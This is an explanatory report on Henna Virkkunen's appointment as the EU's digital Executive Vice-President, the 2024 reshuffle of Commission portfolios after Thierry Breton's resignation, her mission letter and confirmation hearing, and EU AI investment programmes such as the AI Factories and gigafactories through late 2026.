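# Henna Virkkunen's appointment and the 2024 reorganisation of EU digital policy

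## How the digital jobs were divided before and after September 2024

Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician, has been the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy since 1 December 2024. She is in charge of most EU digital policy, including the EU's law on artificial intelligence. "Tech sovereignty" means Europe's ability to make its own technological choices without depending on a single dominant foreign supplier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's President, announced the appointment on 17 September 2024, when she presented the team for her second five-year term. Thierry Breton of France, the commissioner most associated with EU technology regulation, had resigned the day before and accused von der Leyen of arranging his removal. Until then, Breton had shared the digital work with Margrethe Vestager of Denmark.

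### The Commission, its President and the AI Act

The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. It is run by the College of Commissioners, 27 politicians including the President, one from each EU country. Governments nominate the commissioners, and the President then gives each one a portfolio, the policy area for which that commissioner is responsible. DW's *EU's von der Leyen unveils new European Commission* (2024) put the permanent staff at about 32,000. They work in departments called directorates-general, or DGs, most of which answer to a single commissioner. DG CONNECT handles digital policy.

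An Executive Vice-President is a commissioner whom the President also asks to guide other commissioners' work on a broad theme. The role does not include the power to command them. The College makes decisions collectively, and an Executive Vice-President has one vote, like every other commissioner.

The President's power to assign these jobs comes from two treaty articles. Article 17(6) of the Treaty on European Union lets the President decide the Commission's internal organisation, appoint vice-presidents from among the commissioners and require a commissioner to resign (separate rules apply to the High Representative for foreign policy). Under Article 248 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the President allocates responsibilities among the commissioners and may change them during the term, and the commissioners carry out their duties under the President's authority.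 Parliament votes on the Commission as a whole and can block a candidate through its hearings, but neither Parliament nor the national governments have a formal say in how responsibilities are allocated.

The most important AI file here is the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, about six weeks before Breton resigned. It imposes stricter duties where the risk is greater. It bans a few uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and puts heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess who gets credit. For chatbots, the main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems are subject to few new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are the kind used in chatbots. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training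 material, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Lawmakers scheduled the duties to apply in stages between February 2025 and August 2027, but loosened that timetable in 2026. The AI Office, which supervises the general-purpose models, is part of DG CONNECT, so the commissioner responsible for DG CONNECT is also responsible for the AI Office.

### Vestager and Breton, 2019–2024

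Von der Leyen's first College had three Executive Vice-Presidents. According to the Centre for European Policy's *Von der Leyen's tasks for the new EU Commission* (2019), each coordinated a group of commissioners on a core theme and also ran a policy area of their own. Vestager's theme was "A Europe Fit for the Digital Age" and her own area was competition. Under the European Commission's *Allocation of portfolios and supporting services* (2019), she had DG Competition for competition policy and help from the Secretariat-General, the Commission's central department, for the digital theme, but no digital department.

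The commissioner for the internal market oversaw DG CONNECT, DG GROW (industry, small firms and the single market) and a new department for defence industry and space. Von der Leyen had intended the post for Sylvie Goulard, a French politician, but Parliament rejected her in October 2019. Breton, also a French politician and a former chief executive of the IT company Atos, took it instead.

The two jobs overlapped from the start. According to the Centre for European Policy's breakdown, Vestager and the internal market commissioner shared responsibility for the "European approach" to AI, improving technological sovereignty and the Digital Services Act, the law on how online platforms deal with illegal content. Breton's official list of duties, on the European Commission's *Thierry Breton* page, includes "leading" on that act and strengthening technological sovereignty, including in AI. Vestager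 and Valdis Dombrovskis, a fellow Executive Vice-President, were to lead industrial strategy with the internal market commissioner's help, but devising such a strategy is also on Breton's list. Vestager had the higher rank and the duty to coordinate, but the civil servants who would draft the digital laws reported to Breton.

Two other commissioners also handled parts of digital policy, with Didier Reynders of Belgium leading on privacy and Věra Jourová of Czechia on media freedom and online disinformation (Kroet, 2024, *Is Thierry Breton the best candidate to replace himself as digital commissioner?*).

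### 16 and 17 September 2024

France had nominated Breton for a second term, and DW's *French EU commissioner quits after clash with von der Leyen* (2024) described his reappointment to a major role as a formality until then. But his relations with von der Leyen were poor. Liboreiro's *With Breton out, Ursula von der Leyen tightens her grip on power* (2024) dated their public quarrel to March 2024, when Breton questioned whether the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) believed in von der Leyen, its own candidate. In August he wrote to warn Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, about harmful content before a live interview with Donald Trump. The Commission indicated that von der Leyen had not seen the letter beforehand.

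On the morning of Monday 16 September, Breton resigned with immediate effect in a letter he posted on X. In the letter, which ABC News' *A French member of the European Commission resigns* quoted at length, he told von der Leyen that a few days earlier "you asked France to withdraw my name", for personal reasons she had never raised with him. He wrote that she had offered France "an allegedly more influential portfolio" in return. He called this further evidence of "questionable governance".

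A spokeswoman, Arianna Podesta, said that von der Leyen had learned of Thierry Breton's resignation that morning, accepted it and thanked him (The Brussels Times, *Commissioner Thierry Breton resigns over questionable governance*, 2024). The Commission would neither confirm nor deny that von der Leyen had pressed France to nominate someone else, saying that her dealings with EU leaders rested on "trust and confidentiality" (Euronews, 2024).

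The accusation therefore rests on Breton's word and on anonymous sources, who broadly support his account of the exchange. Rose and Foo, writing for Reuters, described France as giving up Breton to keep a big portfolio, and cited a source who said that President Emmanuel Macron had negotiated a "beefed up" internal market and industry post. People close to Macron told Reuters that he cared more about the portfolio than about who the commissioner was. These accounts don't establish who proposed the exchange, or why.

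Within hours Macron nominated Stéphane Séjourné, his outgoing foreign minister. That night von der Leyen gave Breton's internal market portfolio to Vestager for the rest of the term. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the non-replacement of a Member of the Commission* (2024), in its text of 8 October, left the French seat empty on the ground that less than two months of the term remained. The handover was delayed until 1 December, so for almost eleven weeks Vestager held both the coordinating role and the portfolio she had been coordinating.

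On Tuesday 17 September von der Leyen met the leaders of Parliament's political groups and then the press. Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen unveils her proposed team for College of Commissioners* reports that she showed the group leaders the structure without attaching names to the portfolios. An hour or two later, everyone knew that Virkkunen had the digital job and Séjourné the industrial one.

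### Where the work went

Parliament approved the new College on 27 November. On the day the College took office, von der Leyen set its division of labour in a formal decision, the European Commission's *Organisation of responsibilities of the Members of the Commission* (2024). The new division compares with the 2019 allocation as follows.

| Work | 2019–2024 | From 1 December 2024 | Department now |
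|---|---|---|---|
| Digital policy, including the AI Act | Breton | Henna Virkkunen (Finland) | DG CONNECT |
| Guiding digital policy across the College | Vestager | Henna Virkkunen | None listed for this role |
| Industry and the single market | Breton | Stéphane Séjourné (France) | DG GROW |
| Defence industry and space | Breton | Andrius Kubilius (Lithuania) | DG Defence Industry and Space |
| Competition | Vestager | Teresa Ribera (Spain) | DG Competition |
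| Start-ups | Breton | Ekaterina Zaharieva (Bulgaria) | DG Research and Innovation, with a new task force |
| The Commission's own IT | Johannes Hahn (Austria) | Henna Virkkunen | DG Digital Services |

Breton's three departments now answer to three different people. Virkkunen has one of the departments, plus the smaller in-house IT department, previously under the budget commissioner. The departments that moved whole also changed slightly. DG GROW lost its units for tourism and skills and gained those that run InvestEU, an EU investment programme, as Agence Europe's *'von der Leyen II' Commission adopts its internal working rules* reported in December.

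Virkkunen has both Vestager's kind of rank and Breton's digital department, which nobody had held together between 2019 and Breton's resignation. The areas she oversees also extend far beyond technology, to border management, organised crime, the rule of law and defence. Agence Europe's *Finland's Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty* listed the commissioners whose work she would oversee as those for defence and space, for home affairs and migration, and for democracy, justice and the rule of law. The last of these, Michael McGrath of Ireland, is also responsible for consumer protection. He inherited data protection from Reynders, as Kroet and Armangau (2024) expected in *These Commissioners will be in charge of EU tech policy*.

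Under the 2019 allocation, Breton oversaw both DG CONNECT and the defence department for almost five years. The technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE (2024) welcomed the new allocation and wrote that Virkkunen's portfolio linked the digital and defence agendas "for the first time", which is hard to reconcile with Breton's earlier role. If anything, the formal link is now looser, because Virkkunen guides Kubilius's work but does not run his department.

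### Did Breton's exit create the post?

Virkkunen's mission letter, the President's written instructions to her, is dated the day after Breton resigned. Séjourné's letter has the same date, according to the European Commission's *Stéphane Séjourné* (2024) page. We can tell from the date when von der Leyen issued the letters, but not whether she designed the jobs before or after Breton resigned.

Most of the evidence from before Breton's resignation suggests that von der Leyen had already broken up his portfolio. She had promised Parliament a defence commissioner, which would have removed one of his three departments whoever France nominated. On 3 September the German newspaper Die Welt reported that Breton would become an executive vice-president with a new portfolio for industry and strategic autonomy; Brussels Signal's *Von der Leyen to reward X-bashing Breton with VP promotion, leak claims*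 (2024) repeated the report in English. The next day Agence Europe asked in *Future EU College of Commissioners* (2024) who would get the digital portfolio, treating it as a separate job and not an especially coveted one. The news service later cited that article when it wrote that Virkkunen's profile had made her the most likely candidate. On 9 September, a week before the resignation, Euronews' *Von der Leyen's big reveal* (2024) described a table circulating within the EPP that also listed Breton for "Industry and Strategic Autonomy". By then von der Leyen had also made clear that she would appoint no vice-presidents below the executive rank.

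Leaks like these can be wrong. Die Welt's leak put Wopke Hoekstra of the Netherlands in charge of trade and Jozef Síkela of Czechia in charge of energy, but neither got that job. The EPP table gave Spain's Ribera the "digital green transition", so some of the digital responsibilities may still have been intended for her a week before the announcement.

Titles may also have changed late. IBTimes UK reported that Macron's office was proposing Séjourné for a portfolio centred on "industrial and technological sovereignty". He received industry, but the word "sovereignty" went into Virkkunen's title. Most likely, digital policy was separated from industry before Breton resigned, and some names and titles were still undecided in the final days. It is unclear whether Breton would have kept the word "sovereignty", or when von der Leyen settled on Virkkunen.

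### Better coordination, or a stronger President?

Von der Leyen explained the changes in terms of coordination. In *Press statement by President von der Leyen on the next College*, von der Leyen (2024) said that she had "dissipated the former rigid stovepipes", meaning departments that work in isolation, and credited the idea to the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. Her first College had eight vice-presidents on two levels, while the second has six, each with their own portfolio. She called the result leaner and "more interactive and interlinked".

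Virkkunen now both coordinates digital policy and runs the department that carries it out. This ended the old overlap between Vestager and Breton, but new overlaps replaced it. Under her letter (European Commission, 2024), Virkkunen is to "help set up" a European AI Research Council, while Kroet and Armangau reported that Zaharieva would set one up. In *Von der Leyen's portfolio paradoxes*, Schickler (2024) thought the compound briefs risked making the Commission look like "tangled spaghetti". In *Digital and innovation policy*, Table.Media (2024) saw potential for conflict in the number of commissioners with digital tasks.

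The rival explanation is that von der Leyen wanted weaker colleagues. In *The new European Commission*, a column published the day after the announcement, Kramer (2024) wrote that "power centres like Timmermans, Vestager and Breton are missing" and wondered whether the slate was meant to be weak. Liboreiro took the resignation as a signal that "allegiance will be appreciated, dissent will not". The paperwork gives this explanation some support. Virkkunen's letter requires her to work "under my guidance" on every digital task and to attend a reporting meeting with the President every six months, which Agence Europe called a departure from the first term. Von der Leyen also reserved the right to review the structure of the College, and each member's mission, in connection with the next long-term budget.

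The argument is weaker as an account of motive. Frans Timmermans, the Dutch climate chief of the first College, left in 2023 to run for office at home. Vestager's departure was already known in August, before the row over Breton. Governments, not the President, choose most of the commissioners, and Breton's case is the only one with a direct allegation that von der Leyen had someone removed. Titles are also a poor measure of strength. IP Quarterly's *Von der Leyen's College Coup* pointed out that Dombrovskis lost his executive vice-presidency but received the economy portfolio.

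Both explanations can be true, and the new structure is consistent with either. With Breton's portfolio split in three, industry, digital and defence policy need agreement among three commissioners where one used to be enough. If they fail to agree, President von der Leyen is best placed to decide, and this would be so even if she had thought only about coordination.

### Why Virkkunen

Von der Leyen gave no detailed public reason for choosing Virkkunen, but her credentials were solid. Virkkunen had been Finland's education minister from 2008 to 2011 and minister for public administration and local government from 2011 to 2014, also taking on transport in the last months. She then spent ten years in the European Parliament, where she sat on the industry, research and energy committee, the special committee on artificial intelligence and the inquiry into the Pegasus spyware.

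Virkkunen's legislative work as an MEP was mostly on platforms and cybersecurity. Kroet's *What were tech commissioner-designate Virkkunen's policy concerns as an MEP?* lists reports on online platforms and on the cybersecurity of the EU institutions, and a role as her group's negotiator on security requirements for digital products. Of the 76 written questions she put to the Commission in her second term, about 15 concerned technology and industry, including several on copyright and audiovisual matters. Kroet and Armangau wrote that she had led Parliament's work on the Digital Services Act. That seems to overstate her role, because Kroet's later review lists only an opinion on the act, which is one committee's contribution to a text that another committee leads. The review lists no report on the AI Act.

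Politics also helped Virkkunen. In August Kroet had suggested that the shortage of women among the nominees might work in her favour, since von der Leyen could reward a country that nominated a woman by giving it a major technology job. The first round of nominations would have produced a College with about 22% women, a figure von der Leyen called "unacceptable". She raised it to 40% and gave women four of the six top posts. Virkkunen also belonged to von der Leyen's political family, the EPP, and had far more experience of technology policy than most of the other nominees.

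## What the mission letter asked and what Virkkunen promised Parliament

Virkkunen's mission letter, dated 17 September (European Commission, 2024), became public on the day von der Leyen announced her job. It begins with several pages of instructions for every commissioner, such as attending Parliament and visiting the member states. Von der Leyen then gives Virkkunen two roles with very different powers.

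### Two roles in one letter

As Executive Vice-President, Virkkunen was to "guide" or "help guide" other commissioners' work on border management, organised crime, the rule of law and the European Defence Union (a plan for a single market in defence goods and more investment in them). She was also to pay close attention to the European Democracy Shield, a planned programme against disinformation and foreign interference.

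The second role was the Digital and Frontier Technologies portfolio, for which the letter used stronger verbs. Virkkunen was to "lead", "develop" and "ensure", under von der Leyen's guidance and with the support of her two departments. The letter's list for this portfolio has nineteen items, from computer chips and broadband to hospital cybersecurity and social media influencers, and only one is mainly about AI. Table.Media's *Henna Virkkunen* (2024) describes her list of duties as longer than those of other commissioners.

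Neither role was guaranteed to last the full five years, because von der Leyen tied her planned review of the College to the new spending priorities of the next long-term budget, due to start in 2028. She gave no date for the review and did not single out any job.

The mission letters changed before the College took office, and the Commission published the revised versions on 1 December. Table.Media's *Von der Leyen weakens mandate to end fossil fuel subsidies* (2024) found softer wording in the letter to Wopke Hoekstra, the climate commissioner. The Commission also lists a letter of that date for Virkkunen. Any changes to hers left the main AI tasks in place, since the summary of her duties on the Commission's *Henna Virkkunen* page still includes the AI strategy, the research council and the computing law that von der Leyen had requested in September. MEPs had only the September letter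 when they questioned her.

### Implementing the AI Act, enforcing the platform laws

The September letter covers the AI Act without naming it, as part of the "European Digital Rulebook", von der Leyen's term for EU digital laws as a whole. She asked for the rulebook's "timely and predictable implementation", and asked Virkkunen to prioritise guidance and technical standards that make compliance easier. Within a year, Virkkunen was also to check whether the growing body of digital law suited small and medium-sized firms and "small midcaps", companies just above that size.

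Under the mission letter's general instructions, every commissioner was to help cut companies' reporting obligations by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms. Each was also to "stress test" existing EU law and propose ways to remove overlaps and contradictions.

Von der Leyen was blunter about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms from using their size to shut out competitors. She wanted "rapid and effective" enforcement of both, though she softened this a little with the words "whenever necessary" and a request for long-term "compliance dialogues" with the companies.

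Timing explains part of the contrast. The two platform laws already applied, and the Commission had open cases under them, while the first AI Act duties would not apply until February 2025. But the letter was meant to cover five years, and von der Leyen could have asked for firm enforcement of the AI Act once its duties took effect. Her instructions could also conflict. If technical standards, which take a long time to write, came late, Virkkunen would have to apply the law without them or seek a delay.

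### "Safer and more trustworthy"

The letter's main reference to AI safety is a single phrase in the instruction that Virkkunen "lead work on boosting Artificial Intelligence innovation, making it safer and more trustworthy". The rest of the item covers computing power, new uses of AI and research, and sets no safety task. Von der Leyen had used much the same words in her Political Guidelines of July 2024, the programme for her second term, to describe what the AI Act was already achieving, before turning to innovation as the next task. The Commission's current summary of Virkkunen's duties includes "boosting Artificial Intelligence innovation" but omits the words about safety and trust.

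Elsewhere, the letter describes AI as a tool for the police, a way to automate the Commission's own work "in a safe and secure way", and a subject on which the EU should lead global rule-making. It does not mention extreme risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control. Virkkunen's department was still responsible under the AI Act for supervising the most powerful models, but von der Leyen set her no goal or reporting date for that work.

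### The investment tasks

On AI investment von der Leyen was more specific, though only one of the tasks had a deadline.

| Task | Deadline in the letter | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Give AI start-ups and industry access to supercomputers through the AI Factories | First 100 days | Political Guidelines |
| Write an Apply AI Strategy for new uses in industry and public services | None | Political Guidelines |
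| Help set up a European AI Research Council | None | Political Guidelines |
| Develop a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing capacity | None | Draghi report |
| Develop a single EU-wide cloud policy for public administrations and their purchasing | None | Draghi report |

Von der Leyen took the first three tasks almost word for word from the July guidelines, including the 100-day deadline. The two cloud tasks were newer. Draghi had published his report on 9 September, eight days before the date on the letter, and von der Leyen credited him with the idea for the act. The act was also meant to create a framework for giving innovative small firms "computational capital", meaning computing power supplied much as an investor supplies money.

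The mission letter lists things for Virkkunen to build but gives no funding amount for them. Von der Leyen wrote that she wanted an "Investment Commission" and asked every commissioner to help design the next long-term budget.

### The written answers

Before her hearing, Virkkunen answered the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate* in writing. The answers came out on 23 October, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen promises to pursue digital policy focused on competitiveness* (2024).

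Her firmest promise was to launch at least five AI Factories within the first 100 days, whereas the letter had asked only for "access". The promise was fairly safe because groups of countries had already submitted seven proposals by early November, involving 15 member states. "Launch" could also mean announcing factories before all their new supercomputers were in place. When the first factories were announced, Agence Europe's *EU launches first AI factories to accelerate innovation and development in Europe* reported that five new supercomputers would follow in 2025 and 2026.

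To make her case for the Cloud and AI Development Act, Virkkunen wrote that only 8% of EU businesses used AI, 33% used cloud computing, and Europe had a third of the data-centre capacity of the United States. A few very large providers, often based overseas, dominated the European cloud market. Her model was the Chips Act, the EU's law to attract semiconductor factories, which she credited with drawing about €80 billion in projects. The new act would support energy-efficient computing, give priority to large "first-of-a-kind" facilities and make cloud services more secure. She did not say how much investment it should attract.

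She also wanted the market to stay open to foreign cloud providers, with "sovereign cloud" services for especially sensitive uses. This aim was narrower than replacing American suppliers, but the act would still have to settle the large question of which uses count as sensitive enough.

The mission letter did not name the AI Act, but Virkkunen did when the internal market committee asked how she would reconcile faster AI development with safety and trust. She replied that there was no contradiction, because trust and excellence in AI were "two sides of the same coin", and said she would prioritise "timely and predictable implementation" of the act. She argued that the act imposes duties according to risk and replaces 27 possible sets of national rules with one. It also makes exceptions for research and provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under a regulator's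 supervision.

This argument is most convincing for companies whose products carry little risk, since the act imposes few requirements on them. It is less convincing for makers of high-risk systems, who must meet detailed requirements and need technical standards to know how to comply. Virkkunen partly conceded this when she wrote that "we have no time to lose on setting standards". She preferred that the existing standards bodies produce the standards, but would "carefully assess" how the Commission could deliver them.

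Virkkunen promised guidelines on the practices that the AI Act would ban from 2 February 2025. In her answer on copyright, she mentioned the code of practice for general-purpose models, which was then being drafted, and discussed summaries of training data and licences for creative work. She did not discuss what the code should require on serious risks from the most powerful models.

Her most specific safety commitments were about weapons. She promised to seek binding international agreements on "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of military systems, and said EU defence funds would not pay for autonomous lethal systems without substantial human oversight in selecting and engaging human targets. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for military use, so it could not impose these limits.

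Virkkunen also promised to simplify the digital rulebook wherever she saw an opportunity. She said she could consider changes to the two platform laws when they came up for review, in November 2025 for the Digital Services Act and six months later for the Digital Markets Act. In her answers on AI, she did not propose amending or postponing the AI Act.

### The hearing of 12 November 2024

The industry and internal market committees questioned Virkkunen for just over three hours, a week after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The transcript, the European Parliament's *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (2024), shows that she kept close to her written answers. She wanted Europe to become an "AI continent" and the AI Act to be "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation".

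Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, asked Virkkunen how she would make up for weaknesses in the text of the AI Act and make it easier for companies to comply. Virkkunen said that on her first day she would have her staff list all the reporting obligations in EU digital law, and that after a year she would bring Parliament a "fitness check" of the whole field, but she offered nothing specific on the AI Act. Hahn asked twice whether she would scrap two rules for every new one, and Virkkunen did not answer either time. When Piotr Müller, a Polish conservative, complained of overregulation, Virkkunen gave the targets for cutting reporting as 20% and "more than 30%", both lower than those in her mission letter.

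Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group, asked whether Virkkunen would use Article 19 of the Digital Markets Act to keep existing AI models from stifling competition. That article lets the Commission investigate whether to extend the law to new services. He also feared that governments would use the AI Act's national security exemption to acquire facial recognition databases built from images scraped off the internet. Virkkunen said she would monitor developments in the member states closely and work with Parliament's AI working group, but she did not answer the question about Article 19.

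Henrik Dahl, a Danish member of Virkkunen's own group, asked her how public bodies could adopt AI both effectively and safely. She acknowledged known cases of automated systems discriminating against people, and said that the AI Act therefore set higher standards for decisions on matters such as recruitment and social benefits. Because of these safeguards, she said, governments should use AI "without fear". She was presenting the AI Act as a reason to adopt AI faster, which fits the mission letter well.

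Paulius Saudargas of Lithuania, also from her group, said that Europe looked less like an AI continent than "an AI-uninhabited island" and asked for more detail on her plans. Virkkunen admitted that her list of initiatives might sound "a little bit bureaucratic", but said that Europe needed all of them. She said the research council was meant to bring the world's best AI researchers together in Europe. Marc Botenga of the Left group asked for a timeline and a budget for European digital infrastructure, and asked how she would keep public money from strengthening the companies that already dominated AI. Virkkunen gave no timeline or budget, but said that the investments would "cost a lot", as would failing to make them, and pointed to the Digital Markets Act as the check on dominant firms.

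Virkkunen gave figures for staff. The AI Office had 70 people and was due to have 130 the following year. The team enforcing the Digital Services Act had about 100 and was due to reach 200 by the end of 2025. No MEP asked about extreme risks from AI, and she did not bring them up.

### American platforms and a very broad job

The sharpest political questions were about American technology companies. JD Vance, the US vice-president-elect, had suggested that American support for NATO could depend on how the EU treated Musk's platform X. Laura Ballarín Cereza, a Spanish socialist, asked Virkkunen to commit to "confront, not only call" the new administration and the big companies. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, asked whether she would stand firm when the time came to impose fines.

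Virkkunen gave much the same reply each time, that everyone who does business in Europe must respect European rules and that she would use all the tools in the law. Near the end, Hanna Gedin, a Swedish member of the Left group, asked her to guarantee that she would apply the Digital Services Act whatever Washington threatened. Virkkunen answered in one sentence, which did not mention the United States. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen wants to boost European investment* concluded that she had struggled to reassure MEPs that she could stand up to the big US platforms.

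Her answer was firm enough on the law, but she avoided saying how the Commission would respond if the United States retaliated. Several members of right-wing groups also accused the Commission of censorship, and Virginie Joron of France asked whether the "harassment" of Musk under Breton was over. Tougher language about Washington would have pleased Virkkunen's other critics but provoked these members, and she still needed the committees' approval.

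The breadth of the job also made the hearing disjointed. In one evening Virkkunen answered questions on floods in Valencia, pirated sports broadcasts, rural broadband, migration and the regions along the Russian border. Agence Europe called the hearing "a bit of a mishmash", though it thought she had made a good impression on her former colleagues. The praise it quoted came from Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP from Virkkunen's own group, who told her that companies needed "more engineers, not more lawyers".

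DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the choice of Virkkunen in September, but warned that the commissioners' instructions still included "lots of new legislation", notably on data, cloud and AI. *Mission Letters*, a Centre for European Policy paper on the digital instructions by Eckhardt, Hoffmann and colleagues, concluded that much in them should have been more ambitious and better structured. On the day Virkkunen took office, BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, sent her its own requests in *The Consumer Mission Letter* (2024).

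### Confirmation

A candidate needs the support of the committees' coordinators, the MEPs who speak for each political group. EPC's *Confirmation hearings 2024* (2024) gave the threshold as two-thirds. The coordinators were due to meet at ten o'clock that night, but the decision took another eight days. The political groups withheld their verdicts on the five executive vice-presidents and on Kaja Kallas, the candidate for High Representative, while they fought over candidates other than Virkkunen, chiefly Spain's Teresa Ribera.

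On 20 November the coordinators, representing at least two-thirds of the committee members who belonged to a political group, agreed that Virkkunen was qualified both to join the College and to do her assigned job. The next day the chairs of the two committees, Budka and Cavazzini (2024), reported the decision in a letter, described her written answers as satisfactory and attached favourable opinions from four other committees. On 27 November Parliament approved the College as a whole by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions.

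## AI investment, December 2024 to December 2026

Virkkunen had until 10 March 2025, her hundredth day in office, to launch the five AI Factories she had promised Parliament. The EU's supercomputing body chose seven on 10 December 2024, nine days after she took office.

### The AI Factories

An AI Factory is a centre built around a public supercomputer. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU and participating countries, runs the programme. One or more countries propose a site, usually at a national supercomputing centre, and EuroHPC's Governing Board chooses among the proposals. The EU and the national governments each pay half, according to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing.

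Start-ups and small firms get free computing time and tailored support, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* page. The support includes training, technical advice and help preparing data for AI.

Virkkunen inherited most of this. The Commission had presented the idea in January 2024. When the call for proposals opened, EUbusiness quoted Breton, who was still in office, promising a "one-stop shop" for start-ups. The first deadline, 4 November 2024, passed four weeks before Virkkunen started.

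The first seven AI factories are in Spain, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg, Sweden, Germany and Greece. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025) put their EU and national funding at €1.5 billion. Six more followed on 12 March 2025, two days after the 100-day mark, with about €485 million in funding, according to Agence Europe's *EU boosts its artificial intelligence development capacity through new AI factories*. Another six in October 2025 brought the total to 19. There are also 13 "antennas", which link countries without a factory to one elsewhere.

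How many of the 19 factories are operating depends on whether a factory counts as operating before its new supercomputer is running. Slides that EuroHPC JU (2026) presented in January showed some supercomputers working, others still being installed and one in procurement. In July 2026, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) still referred to "overseeing the implementation" of all 19. Virkkunen comfortably met the target for selecting sites, but the network was unfinished well over a year later.

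The AI factories also involve less industry than their name suggests. The think tank interface examined thirteen of them and found that all but two of the consortia had a research or academic partner. It warned that limited industry involvement could put off the start-ups and small firms the EU hopes to attract. In a separate study of Poland, interface found that start-ups did want public computing, but that their needs only partly matched what the factories offered.

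### InvestAI and the €200 billion

In early 2025 MEPs on the industry committee again pressed Virkkunen to turn her aims into clear actions. She replied that there was no "miracle solution", as Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends European technological competitiveness in face of criticism* reported. Soon afterwards, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, von der Leyen herself announced the largest figure when she launched InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI.

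Three quarters of the €200 billion was private. The day before, more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral, had announced an initiative for which international investors had "earmarked" €150 billion over five years, according to Fortune (2025). Von der Leyen said Europe would add €50 billion, as BusinessDay reported. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) itemised only €20 billion of this, a fund for four "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, about four times as many as the AI Factories then being set up. The first EU contribution was to come from existing programmes, chiefly Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU.

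Even the €20 billion was only partly public money. *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, put the public share at a third. By the time the gigafactory tender opened in July 2026, the Commission was describing a package of about €30 billion for up to seven sites.

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Private pledges counted in InvestAI | €150 billion over five years | Investors' intentions, outside the EU budget |
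| Europe's addition to those pledges | €50 billion | Only the €20 billion gigafactory fund itemised at launch |
| EU money for gigafactories, first phase | €1 billion | Committed in the current EU budget, but no winners chosen |
| EU money for gigafactories, second phase | €4 billion | Depends on the next long-term budget |
| National money for gigafactories | About €5 billion | Some governments still completing budget procedures |
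| Private money for gigafactories | More than €20 billion | Hoped for |

The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) sets out the tender terms on which the lower rows are based. Up to four smaller projects can each receive €100 million from the EU in the first phase and €400 million in the second. Up to three larger ones can each receive €200 million and then €800 million. The EU's total contribution is therefore up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and the host countries must contribute at least as much.

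The EU money in hand for gigafactories is therefore 0.5% of the €200 billion headline figure. None of it has been spent on computing time, because EuroHPC has not yet chosen a supplier. The AI Factories have separate funding, which the Commission puts at €10 billion, but that figure also includes supercomputers and covers 2021 to 2027, so part of it predates both InvestAI and Virkkunen's appointment.

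### The gigafactory tender

Unlike AI Factories, gigafactories are projects that private consortia build and run, with the public side acting as a large customer that commits in advance to buying computing time. According to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the digital policy think tank Open Future, the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If the host country pays the same share, the consortium must cover the remaining 66%, along with the running costs. Lockwood thought this looked more like a public subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional EuroHPC project.

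EuroHPC's Governing Board selects the winners with help from independent experts and a financial institution. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, national governments do not judge the bids, but each must promise in advance to pay its share of any winning site on its territory. Eighteen countries have signed the purchasing agreement. Portugal, for example, has offered up to €200 million for computing time at a site in Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

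An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for AI gigafactories at 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* page. Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence gigafactories reality* reported that Virkkunen put the investment respondents had in mind at more than €230 billion over three to five years. The proposals were expressions of interest, which required little of the companies.

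The formal process then slipped repeatedly. In October 2025, Virkkunen expected the call to open in January or February 2026. In April, *EU’s AI ‘gigafactories’ project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks* (Bertuzzi and Crofts, 2026) reported that tight budgets and limited access to advanced technology were holding it up. The call opened on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November.

On 22 October Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before a deadline proves little, since bidders on projects this large have few reasons to file early. The next delay was more revealing. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the smaller projects to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial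 commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of November it gave bidders for the larger projects until 30 December, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported. Those bidders include a Spanish consortium with Telefónica and Banco Santander.

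The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction that year. Sites must open within 18 months of signing their contracts. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target, which leaves little time for another delay.

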